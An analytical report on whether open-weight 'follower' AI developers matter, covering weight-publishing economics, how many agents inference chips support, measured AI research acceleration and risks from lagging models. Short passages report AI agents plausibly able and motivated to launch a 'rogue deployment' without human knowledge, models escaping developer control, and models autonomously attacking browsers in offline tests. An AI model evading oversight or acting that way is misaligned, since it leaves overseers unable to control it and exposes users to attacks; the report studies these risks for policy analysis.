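Countries with no frontier developer have a different reason to care about open weights. In June 2026 the US government required Anthropic to obtain licences before giving its two most advanced models to any foreigner. Anthropic couldn't quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone, and companies and governments in allied countries lost access without warning. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) recommend open-weight models as one of several safeguards, because nobody can switch off a copy that a country runs itself. They add that this protection is more exposed to politics than people assume. A country keeps the weights it has already downloaded,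 but it still depends on Chinese or American companies to publish the next version.

Switzerland has tried to avoid that dependence. In September 2025 two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a model trained on public computers, along with its data and training code. The larger version has 70 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. At six operations per weight per token, that took about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly twice what DeepSeek used to pre-train V3, yet its makers compared Apertus with Meta's Llama 3, from 2024. The Swiss team used only data it considered legal to use and covered more than 1,000 languages, which partly explains the difference. Even so, a country that pays for enough compute also needs the methods and experience to get near the frontier, and it would have to pay again every year to stay there.

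### Whether the motives will last

Moonshot's revenue of about $1 billion a year would not pay for one frontier training run, which Matsuoka estimates at $1.5 billion and expects to get much more expensive. A follower can train for much less, but its costs are rising too. Companies that sell only models have started to charge more. According to Mozilla, DeepSeek raised its output prices 2.3- to 4.6-fold in August. *Chinese AI firms shift toward monetization* (Chen, 2026) reports that other leading Chinese developers were raising prices and introducing commercial licences. In July, *China's open AI models may start charging, Goldman says* (Dina, 2026) reported that Goldman Sachs expected this shift to "paid weights".

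Companies with a large complementary business can keep publishing weights for longer. Alibaba's AI products brought in $1.8 billion in one quarter, and Amazon earns money whenever customers run any model on its chips. Free models will therefore probably come increasingly from a few cloud and chip companies, while start-ups publish weights that individuals can use for free but hosting companies must pay for. Either kind of company could stop publishing at short notice, as Meta did.

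Dangerous capabilities give developers another reason to stop publishing weights, since nobody can recall them afterward. OpenAI postponed gpt-oss for this reason, to run more safety tests. But a company that publishes a dangerous model doesn't bear most of the harm, so the danger does little to change its commercial motives unless a government makes it liable or forbids the release. When the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3, its safeguards did not prevent it from attempting cyberattacks, and Moonshot published the weights four days after the institutes published their results. Followers' lag behind the leaders gives some protection, because companies can use a leader's model to repair weaknesses before attackers can exploit them with an open model. That protection would shrink if followers got closer, and governments might then restrict releases whatever the developers wanted.

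### More users, hardly any more lineages

Publishing a model's weights makes its capabilities much more available. Within three weeks of Zhipu publishing GLM-5.3-Flash, customers could buy it from 26 other companies. But they all sold the same model, so the number of model lineages didn't change.

Adapting a published model doesn't create a new lineage either. Cursor, an American company that makes coding software, built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and did much further training of its own. Its customers got a new product that Cursor couldn't have made without Moonshot's weights. If Moonshot stopped publishing, Cursor would have to find another base model or pay to train one, and it couldn't learn how to train one from published weights. Mozilla checked 16 notable open releases and found that none disclosed enough about the training data to meet the usual definition of open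 source.

A release can even reduce the number of lineages. The Chinese start-up 01.AI stopped pre-training its own largest models in early 2025 and began selling services built on DeepSeek's. Several other Chinese start-ups also stopped competing to build general-purpose models, a shift that Caixin Global (2025) attributes to escalating costs. A strong free model makes those costs harder to recover, so DeepSeek's releases probably contributed. But the releases also helped other developers train models from scratch. Mistral, for example, used the design of DeepSeek's V3 for Large 3. Which effect is larger depends on whether a developer lacks methods or customers.

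Companies with customers of their own still see a reason to train models, even though they could download Moonshot's or DeepSeek's weights for free. The Information's *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* describes three Chinese companies from other parts of the technology industry that have begun developing language models from scratch, and compares them to Epic Games, Apple and DoorDash.

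## How many AI agents cheap inference allows

A company needs chips to run AI models whether it trains its own or downloads DeepSeek's, and it can run as many copies as its chips allow. A developer that can't match a rival's best model might therefore hope to make up for it by running more copies of a weaker one.

An *agent*, for this purpose, is one continuously running session of a model that carries out a task with software tools. The number that can run at once is

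number of agents = total inference capacity ÷ capacity that one agent uses

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives figures for a first estimate. It assumes that all 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025, about 40% of the world's AI compute, run Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with a trillion weights. Their output depends on each session's *context*, the text the model has to take into account. The table divides that output by 35 tokens a second, the slowest speed Epoch AI thinks users would accept.

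| Context per agent | Output of all the chips | Agents at 35 tokens a second | Agents per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion tokens a second | about 570 million | about 170 |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion tokens a second | about 170 million | about 50 |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million tokens a second | about 14 million | about 4 |

An agent working on a large program needs a long context, so the bottom row is the most relevant to hard work. That row is probably too low, because the calculation assumes the chips reprocess the whole context for every 1,000 tokens they write. Companies can avoid much of that work by storing the processed context, but then they need somewhere to keep it.

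### Why memory is the limit

AI chips keep a model's weights and the context in high-bandwidth memory, and must read both to generate a token. Kimi K2.6's weights take up 500 gigabytes, but all the sessions on a rack of 72 chips share one reading of them. Each session also needs its own context, which takes up about 0.28 gigabytes at 8,000 tokens and 4.5 gigabytes at 128,000 after compression with latent attention, a method DeepSeek published.

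When Epoch AI compared its calculations with tests on real hardware, the chips reached about 65% of their advertised arithmetic speed but only 30% of their advertised memory speed. When generating text, the chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory.

Agents add to the demand for memory because they keep rereading the same text, and rereading stored text takes little arithmetic but a lot of memory. Downing (2026) reports in *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* that agents on OpenRouter used 7.3 trillion tokens, mostly for rereading, while people used 1.4 trillion. In SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX*, a test with 384 simultaneous agent sessions, a chip with 50% more memory than its predecessor held about 43 million tokens of context, up from 22 million. The room for context nearly doubled, presumably because the model's weights took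 up the same space on both chips.

Memory also limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) therefore use projected memory shipments for 2025 to 2027 to estimate how many GB300 chips could be made, then multiply by the number of agents each chip can run.

### Thirty-three million agents or two billion

Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that 33 million to 171 million agents could run frontier models at the same time. An agent that never stops works 168 hours a week, 4.2 times as long as a full-time employee, so these agents would work as many hours as roughly 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. The United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. If the same chips ran DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper open-weight model, they could support about 1.9 billion agents.

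The choice of model makes the most difference. Epoch AI puts the number of agents at only 30 million to 60 million for Claude Fable 5, a wide range because Anthropic doesn't publish the model's size. Running each session faster also reduces the number. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar* estimates from benchmark data that a GB300 system can serve about 1,106 sessions at the slowest of three speeds and 381 at the fastest, with the cost per million tokens rising from 0.6 to 1.6 cents. Some of the chips may also come into use late because companies have to build data centres for them first.

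Comparing AI agents with employees by hours worked overstates what the agents can do. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported a test of six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from Epoch staff's work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee.

### What falling costs add

If the number of chips is fixed, halving the capacity each agent needs doubles the number of agents that can run. The threefold yearly decline that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to algorithms is a better guide to that growth than prices are.

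If the number of chips grows as well, the two rates multiply. Jason Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold while its arithmetic capacity grew only 2.6-fold. His measure accounts for memory and communication between chips, the source of much of the improvement for agents. The table starts with a million agents of fixed capability and assumes that both rates continue.

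| | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| Same chips, better algorithms (3-fold) | 3 million | 9 million |
| More and better chips (4.6-fold), same algorithms | 4.6 million | 21 million |
| Both | 14 million | 190 million |

The number of agents running the newest model grows much more slowly, because each new frontier model tends to cost more to run than the last. If the capacity each frontier agent needed tripled every year, in line with the smallest rise in running costs that Gundlach and colleagues found, 4.6-fold growth in total capacity would allow only about 1.5 times as many agents each year. If the capacity each agent needed grew more than 4.6-fold, the number of frontier agents would fall. The access effect is therefore much stronger for agents at last year's level than at this year's.

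### Shortage now, perhaps a glut later

Added capacity won't necessarily sit idle. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that demand at current prices was between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. One of its methods assumed that the roughly 14 million software engineers who use AI daily all used it as heavily as staff at the companies that use it most. Meta's employees averaged about a million output tokens a day, and Apple reportedly let some engineers spend $300 a day, enough to buy 25 million tokens from Kimi K2.6.

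Demand seemed to be growing about tenfold a year and supply only 3.4-fold. At those rates, and with contexts of 25,000 tokens, demand would overtake the chips in the table within five months if it started at the top of the range and in about three years if it started at the bottom. With the longest contexts, demand may already exceed supply. The comparison is rough, since those chips are less than half of the world's compute and many tokens come from models much smaller than Kimi K2.6. Li's later figure of 4.6-fold growth would delay the shortage. Epoch AI expects a shortage to raise the price of frontier models and push ordinary users towards smaller ones, which would bring followers more customers.

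Li and Bye raise the possibility of a glut by the end of 2027. If a fifth of the projected compute served paying customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year. The leading developers' revenue would reach only about $1 trillion by then, even if it kept growing fivefold a year. Duane McMullen, a reader, objected that current prices are the wrong basis because they are falling fast. Lower prices would reduce the revenue each agent brings in, and customers would have to find work for many more agents to make up the difference. The number of agents that chips can support is therefore an upper limit on the number at work, which could be far smaller.

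### Earlier estimates

Some earlier estimates counted arithmetic and ignored memory. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, assumed that a developer would run the finished model on its training chips. He put GPT-4's training at 3 × 10²⁵ operations over 115 days, or 3 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. At 10¹² operations per token, the same chips could write 3 million tokens a second, enough for 300,000 copies at a human-like 10 tokens a second. This method is easy to apply to future models. It overstates how many copies those chips can run, because they would often be idle while data loads from memory, but it also leaves out any chips the developer didn't use for training.

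In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated, with wide uncertainty, that OpenAI could run about 7 million "digital workers". Dividing OpenAI's compute by a common estimate of the human brain's computing speed, 10¹⁵ operations a second, gave only about 100,000. The estimate depends heavily on what counts as one worker.

*Compute Forecast* (Romeo Dean, 2025) was written for AI 2027, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. It projects that the world will have the equivalent of 100 million H100 chips by December 2027 and that the leading company will use 15–20% of them. With 6% of its share, the company could run about a million copies of a superintelligent model, each thinking at 50 times human speed.

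That is around 1% of the world's compute. One percent of the 2026 estimate for frontier models is 330,000 to 1.7 million agents, so the two counts agree fairly well. But Dean's copies produce 500 words a second, about 19 times as fast as 35 tokens (about 26 words) a second, because he assumed specialised chips and large algorithmic gains by late 2027. They are also far more capable than any current model, so the similar counts are a poor guide to how much work would get done.

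### Who holds the agents

How many agents someone can run depends on how many chips they have, regardless of who trained the model. Since 2022, 72% of new AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. Most of the rest belongs to cloud companies and other large firms, any of which can run a model whose weights are published. Most agents using DeepSeek's weights, for example, probably run on chips that don't belong to DeepSeek.

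A follower can still run as many agents as a leader if its model is cheap enough:

follower's agents ÷ leader's agents = (follower's chips ÷ leader's chips) × (capacity per leader's agent ÷ capacity per follower's agent)

By Epoch AI's figures, a Fable 5 agent needs between 32 and 63 times as much capacity as a DeepSeek V4 Pro agent. If the ratio is 40 and the leader has enough chips to run a million Fable 5 agents, a follower with a fortieth as many chips could run a million V4 Pro agents, and one with a tenth as many could run four million.

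By the same arithmetic, if the memory shipped through 2027 were divided in the proportions above, China's 10% could support 190 million V4 Pro agents, while the American 72% could support 22 million to 43 million Fable 5 agents. But American companies could also run about 1.4 billion V4 Pro agents on the same chips. A follower has more agents only while the leader chooses to run fewer, better ones, and the leader can use its best agents for hard work and cheap ones for everything else.

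### When numbers can make up for lower capability

Running more agents helps most when the weaker model is already good enough for the task. In an offline test in autumn 2026, Epoch AI had Zhipu's GLM-5.3 attack six recent versions of the Firefox browser, using published security fixes that hadn't yet reached users. The model broke into all six without human help, for about $1,000 each. An attacker with a hundred GLM-5.3 agents could attack many programs at once, and a more capable model would add little where GLM-5.3 already succeeds.

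Running many copies can also help a model that succeeds only occasionally. Kimi K3, for example, finished the British and American institutes' simulated network attack once in ten attempts. At that rate, ten independent attempts would have a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of at least one success, about the same as one attempt by a leading model. In a real network, though, the first failures might alert the defenders. Repeated attempts work best when failure is harmless and success is easy to recognise, as when tests can show whether a program works.

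Repeated attempts soon become impractical on long tasks. Suppose a follower has the model that fails 1% of steps and a leader has the one that fails 0.1%. The last column shows how many complete attempts the follower needs to have the same chance of at least one success as the leader has in a single attempt.

| Steps in the task | Leader succeeds | Follower succeeds | Attempts the follower needs |
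|---|---|---|---|
| 69 | 93% | 50% | 4 |
| 693 | 50% | 0.1% | about 730 |
| 1,386 | 25% | about one in a million | about 320,000 |

If the follower's agents are 40 times cheaper, the follower does much better than the leader on the short task and much worse on the other two. But if the follower can split the 693-step task into ten parts and check each part before starting the next, four attempts at each part give it a 52% chance of finishing, slightly better than the leader's single attempt. This costs as much as four full attempts instead of 730.

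The usefulness of running many agents therefore depends largely on whether people or software can divide the work and check the pieces. Epoch AI's economists think this could limit even automated AI research, because millions of virtual researchers would still have to divide their work, coordinate it and combine the results. Proofs and programs are fairly easy to check in parts, but mistakes in a research plan or business strategy may not show until the end, so someone has to find the good one among a thousand mediocre attempts.

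Running more agents doesn't help with a step that the weaker model can't do at all. For K3, gaining full control of Chrome's JavaScript engine seems to be such a step. Epoch AI also couldn't get GLM-5.3 to repeat its Firefox attack on Chrome, but thinks better prompting or a stronger model might succeed.

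## Whether followers still matter once leaders have transformative AI

Running many copies of a weaker model doesn't help with a task the model can't do at all, and inventing better AI may be such a task. If a leader's models could do it and a follower's couldn't, the leader would have both a better product and a faster way to improve it.

A *transformative capability* is one that lets AI change the economy or the balance of power on the scale of the industrial revolution. Some researchers think a lead of only a few months could let the first company to get there leave everyone else behind. Others expect followers to stay dangerous however far they trail, because the harm a model can do depends on its own abilities and not on its rank. Followers may also matter in some fields and not in others, depending on whether defenders can keep up with attackers.

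### AI that does AI research

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* explains how a short lead could grow. Once AI can do all the work of AI researchers, a company could run far more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers today. They would find better algorithms, which would improve the automated researchers, and so on. The need to build chip factories wouldn't slow this loop, because the company can improve its software using the chips it already owns.

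Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimated its speed. They start from AI that could replace every researcher at a company with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. In their model, the level of software *S* improves at the rate

dS/dt = a × R^λ × S^(1−β), where R = labour^α × (compute for experiments)^(1−α)

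and *a* is a constant. A λ below 1 means that researchers working in parallel partly duplicate each other's work, and a β above 0 means that improvements get harder to find. Since AI does the research, labour grows in proportion to *S*, while compute stays fixed. Each doubling of *S* then takes 2^(p × (1/r − 1)) times as long as the one before, with p = λα and r = λα ÷ β.

Progress speeds up if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. Davidson and Houlden's median for *r* is 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. With an illustrative value of 0.3 for *p*, each doubling takes 3% less time than the last if *r* is 1.2, 14% less if it is 3.6, and 37% more if it is 0.4.

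In the median case, the loop accelerates only slightly, and most of the speed comes from the initial jump. Davidson and Houlden expect full automation to make software progress about eight times as fast as in 2020–2024, though anything from twofold to 32-fold is possible. They assume software accounts for half of recent AI progress, so an eightfold speed-up would produce roughly four years of ordinary progress each year, even if the company added no chips.

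They give about a 60% chance that the loop would compress more than three years of progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into that time. They also give a 40% chance of at least three years' progress in four months or less. The best open-weight models trail by about four months, so a follower at that distance would fall three years behind in capability during such a burst. Three years is roughly the gap between GPT-2 and GPT-3.5.

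Kokotajlo and his co-authors describe a faster version in the scenario *AI 2027*. Davidson and Houlden estimate that it fits ten years of progress into 13 months, and they think the loop has about a 20% chance of exceeding that pace. Kokotajlo's group says that much of the scenario is guesswork, and Davidson and Houlden have little confidence in their own specific numbers.

Several things could keep a lead like this from being decisive. Davidson and Houlden assume that nobody pauses to check whether the new systems are safe or legal. They also expect software to approach a limit after 6 to 16 tenfold improvements. A follower that kept going would then catch up, so the leader would have to do something the follower couldn't undo while it was still ahead. A rival state that saw this coming might sabotage the leader's project first. Davidson and Houlden also cite an essay in which Erdil and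 a co-author doubt that the loop would outlast a single tenfold improvement in algorithms, which is about one year of progress at recent rates.

### How the lag changes when the leader speeds up

The steady-lag formula assumes that leader and follower improve at the same rate. Suppose instead that a follower is four months behind when the leader's pace doubles. The table shows their positions a year later, with effective compute growing 12-fold a year at the old pace.

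| Follower's pace | Lag | Gap in capability, in months of progress at the old pace | Leader's effective compute ÷ follower's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles at the same moment | 2 months | 4 | 2.3 |
| Doubles four months later, once the follower reaches the level at which the leader sped up | 4 months | 8 | 5.2 |
| Never changes | 8 months | 16 | 27 |

If the follower never speeds up, its lag after *t* months is (t + 4) ÷ 2, so it grows by half a month every month. The middle row is closest to the argument for a decisive lead. In that row, the follower repeats each of the leader's steps four months later, so the lag in months stays constant while the gap in capability doubles. At ten times the old pace, a four-month lag would equal more than three years of progress at the old pace.

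### What the leading companies report

The strongest evidence that AI already speeds up AI research comes from Anthropic. METR staff spent 11 weeks at the company and reviewed its internal data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, although METR wouldn't be surprised by a speed-up near 1.3-fold or 3-fold. The speed-up on the company's capability index was 1.9-fold, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

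When METR included other developers' models, the speed-up fell to 1.4-fold. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do. If the earlier scores were too low, the 1.9-fold figure overstates the speed-up.

According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, and it saw no obvious bottleneck in the coming year. It guessed, with much less confidence, that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. Outsiders can't check that guess because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". If that is accurate, Anthropic knows things about research that followers haven't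 worked out.

Anthropic's public statements had been more cautious. In August it said AI wasn't yet making its research twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of the same document. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

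*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that AI must speed up researchers by much more than a factor of two to double the pace of progress, because capability comes from compute as well as from better methods. Effective compute grows 12-fold when compute grows fourfold and algorithmic efficiency grows threefold. Doubling that pace means 144-fold growth, and if compute still grew only fourfold, algorithmic efficiency would have to grow 36-fold. On a logarithmic scale, that is 3.3 times as fast as threefold growth, slightly above the two to three times that Cotra uses. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment.

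Better methods depend on experiments as well as on researchers. If the two matter equally, research output rises with the square root of labour, so doubling or tripling the pace of work on methods takes four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises the figure to about ten, because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff informally report a 12-fold gain.

Kwa (2026), also at METR, addressed the question using the amount of code Anthropic's staff merged, which was eight times as much a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He infers that coding agents alone more than doubled each researcher's output, provided the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree.

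OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October the company's agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that they succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of the tasks that involved writing complex inference code. OpenAI still calls humans central to AI development. Because the slowest essential step limits the speed of a research project, doubling the number of finished tasks doesn't necessarily double the pace of research.

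Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of the lab's research, although AI had automated some parts of the work. A month later the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

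Both statements could be true. The report was about whether research as a whole had sped up, while Kavukcuoglu was talking about AI that helps design, train and debug new models. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) notes that he did not go as far as saying the loop runs on its own. The four Gemini 4 releases he was explaining came out between 13 October and 18 November, so three of them may also reflect progress that the report was too early to cover. The report is better evidence because it rests on measurements, while an interview gives a company a chance to promote its products.

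Google's results suggest that a company can stay at the top even if its research isn't accelerating. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gave the model 53 points on its Intelligence Index, level with GPT-6 Astra and 23 points above Google's best comparable model from seven months earlier. Google DeepMind attributed the improvement to more compute and investment in its organisation.

### Whether followers speed up too

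A follower can do research with its own models, which are about as good as the leader's were a few months earlier. It may also be able to buy access to a leader's public model. Both suggest that followers will eventually speed up too, as in the middle row of the table.

Having less compute puts followers at a disadvantage. By Cotra's square-root rule, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute for experiments needs ten times as much labour to match the leader's research output. AI agents could supply that labour, but they would run on the same scarce chips as the experiments. At OpenAI, the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. A company with 500 researchers that bought as much per researcher would spend about $300 million in a working year, roughly twice what MiniMax spent on research compute in the first nine months of 2025. The company could spend less by using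 its own models, but they would be less helpful.

Released models provide a rough test of whether the leaders' advantage is growing. Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were three months behind the frontier in October 2025, about when Anthropic's acceleration began. If the leaders' pace had then doubled while the followers' stayed the same, the lag would have grown to eight and a half months by December 2026. Even with the 1.4-fold speed-up, it would have grown to six months. The measured lag that December was still about three months.

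One explanation is that followers have sped up almost as much as leaders, with their own AI or by copying and distilling. Another is that most of the acceleration does not show in leaders' public models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds that Anthropic's internal models contradict the view that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued as before, which the released Claude models alone could support. Adding the latest of the internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7-fold to 1.9-fold.

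Delays between training and release matter more as research speeds up. A delay like the one before Mythos's public release can turn a four-month lag in public releases into a real lag of nearly eight months. If the leader is progressing twice as fast as before, that lag equals about 15 months of progress at the old pace. During the delay, the leader's researchers can use the unreleased model, and followers can't distil it.

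An article in Lawfare, which covers law and national security, argues that rules on releasing models miss some of the most serious future risks, because those might come from models that companies use only internally. Any count of followers that starts from released models would miss these internal models too.

### Danger that doesn't depend on rank

Some dangers begin once a model can do certain things, such as help a novice make a biological weapon or escape its developer's control. On this view, each model lineage that gains such an ability adds a risk, even if another lineage gained it first.

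If each such lineage had a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, independently of the others, the total risk would be 4% with the two developers that were within three months of the public frontier in December 2026, 13% with the seven within six months, and about 22% with the 12 within a year. The 2% is only an example, and the chances are not really independent. Developers that share designs or distil the same model could share faults, which would make them more likely to fail together. Later developers might be safer, because they can copy the leaders' precautions, or more dangerous, because they can't afford them.

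The risk begins with the leaders. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, four of the 12 developers. The study concluded that agents at these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge. The British and American tests of Kimi K3's cyber capabilities were much narrower.

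The number of lineages understates the risk of misuse, because a single published model can reach every attacker with enough hardware. *AI risks from non-state actors*, a collection of essays that Brookings published from a dialogue between American and Chinese participants, examines whether the two governments could coordinate against such misuse. All 12 developers are American or Chinese, so an agreement between the two countries could cover every lineage now within a year of the frontier. It would do little about weights that people have already downloaded.

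Followers also limit how a leader can use its lead. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called in September for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. A leader four months ahead can stop for four months before a follower that keeps working catches up. Even a follower that never takes the lead can therefore determine how cautious a leader thinks it can be.

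### Time to adapt

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, accepts that models will spread and asks how to use the time before that happens. She was answering a proposal to keep dangerous AI out of malicious hands indefinitely by tracking chips, guarding weights and building safeguards into models.

She argues that a government that wants to watch the frontier can concentrate on the few developers with the largest computing clusters, but one that wants to restrict a fixed capability, such as helping a novice hack a power grid, has a harder task every year because that capability keeps getting cheaper. She estimates that something that once needed a world-class cluster can often run on a good gaming computer within a couple of years. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less and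 less uranium, until inspectors had to watch anyone who owned a large plot of land.

Toner calls the time between a capability's arrival at the frontier and its general spread an *adaptation buffer*. It resembles Heim and Pilz's critical period, but she focuses more on how society uses it. Operators of power grids and hospitals could learn what attacks to expect, and governments could stockpile protective equipment and improve disease monitoring. Good forecasts lengthen the buffer at the start. Developers can also lengthen it at the end by waiting to publish weights, which she favours.

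Earlier work had made similar arguments. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) recommended adaptation as a complement to controls on what AI systems can do. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* adds that nonproliferation is brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint, while resilience spreads defences across society. It also warns that governments that neglect resilience may later feel forced into harsher, less effective measures.

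The effect of faster AI research on the buffer depends on the followers. In the first row of the earlier table, where everyone speeds up together, the buffer shrinks from four months to two. In the middle row it stays at four months, but twice as many new capabilities arrive in that time. The buffer grows only when followers don't speed up, reaching eight months after a year. A growing lead gives society more time to prepare for followers, but it also gives the leader more power over everyone else.

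Toner acknowledges that her strategy might fail if AI advanced very fast and several threats arrived within a few years. She also excludes the risk that AI systems themselves take over, because people have long experience of adapting to the misuse of new tools but none with machines more capable than themselves. Her argument is therefore strong for misuse when AI advances at a moderate pace, but it doesn't settle what happens after a leader automates its research.

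### Attack and defence in different fields

Defenders benefit from a buffer only if they can act within it. In cybersecurity they sometimes can, because one repair protects every user who installs it. Anthropic, for example, offered Mythos to selected companies first. Installation is the weak point, and GLM-5.3 exploited it in its attack on Firefox. Defenders stay ahead only if flaws are found and repaired, and the repairs installed, before followers catch up, which takes four to seven months in cybersecurity by the British estimate.

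The available figures on harm are reassuring but weak. Epoch AI's *AI adoption and use* includes two polls conducted with Ipsos in June and September 2026, after the launch of Claude Fable 5. They found no detectable increase in the share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident.

Polls of this kind would miss a modest rise in incidents. If each had 2,000 respondents, about the size of Epoch AI's March poll on AI use, and 20% reported an incident, a rise to 22% would be within the margin of error. The polls would also miss an attack on a company or a power grid that its customers never noticed. Most importantly, the September poll came before any open-weight model had matched Fable 5 on the Progress Index, so it is better evidence about a leader's model with safeguards than about a follower's model without them.

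Biology probably favours attackers more. The human body can't be updated like software, and the defences Toner lists, such as broad-spectrum antivirals and screening of DNA orders, take years to build. She thought the buffer for models that help novices make known pathogens had already begun by early 2025, when OpenAI reported that its models were close to that point. If the capability takes a couple of years to spread, most of that buffer is gone.

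A leader's better model could help with defence here too, for example by designing vaccines against pathogens that a weaker model helped to create. Toner thinks this would work to some extent in some cases. Someone would still have to test, manufacture and distribute the vaccines. A larger advantage may lead to better designs, but even a very large one might not shorten those steps much.

### Observations that would favour each answer

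The arguments lead to different predictions, and outsiders can check some of them.

| Observation | What it would support |
|---|---|
| Leaders keep speeding up, and followers' lag on unpublished tests grows by half a month or more every month | A lead of months can become decisive |
| Leaders' internal models pull further ahead of the models they release | The same, even if the public lag looks steady |
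| Leaders speed up, but the lag on unpublished tests stays the same or shrinks | Followers will cross each dangerous threshold soon after the leaders |
| Harm in a field rises within months of an open-weight model matching a restricted one | Attackers are outpacing defenders in that field |
| Harm stays flat for a year or more after such a match | Defenders are keeping up, and followers matter less there |

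Checking the first two rows requires data from inside the companies. METR got such data from Anthropic, but Anthropic decided what the public could read, and no outsider has published a comparable study of research speed at a follower. The last two rows will be easier to check. Kimi K3.1 Pro passed Fable 5 on the Progress Index on 4 November 2026, so a 2027 repeat of the Epoch AI and Ipsos poll would be the first to cover a period when anyone could download a model of that general level.
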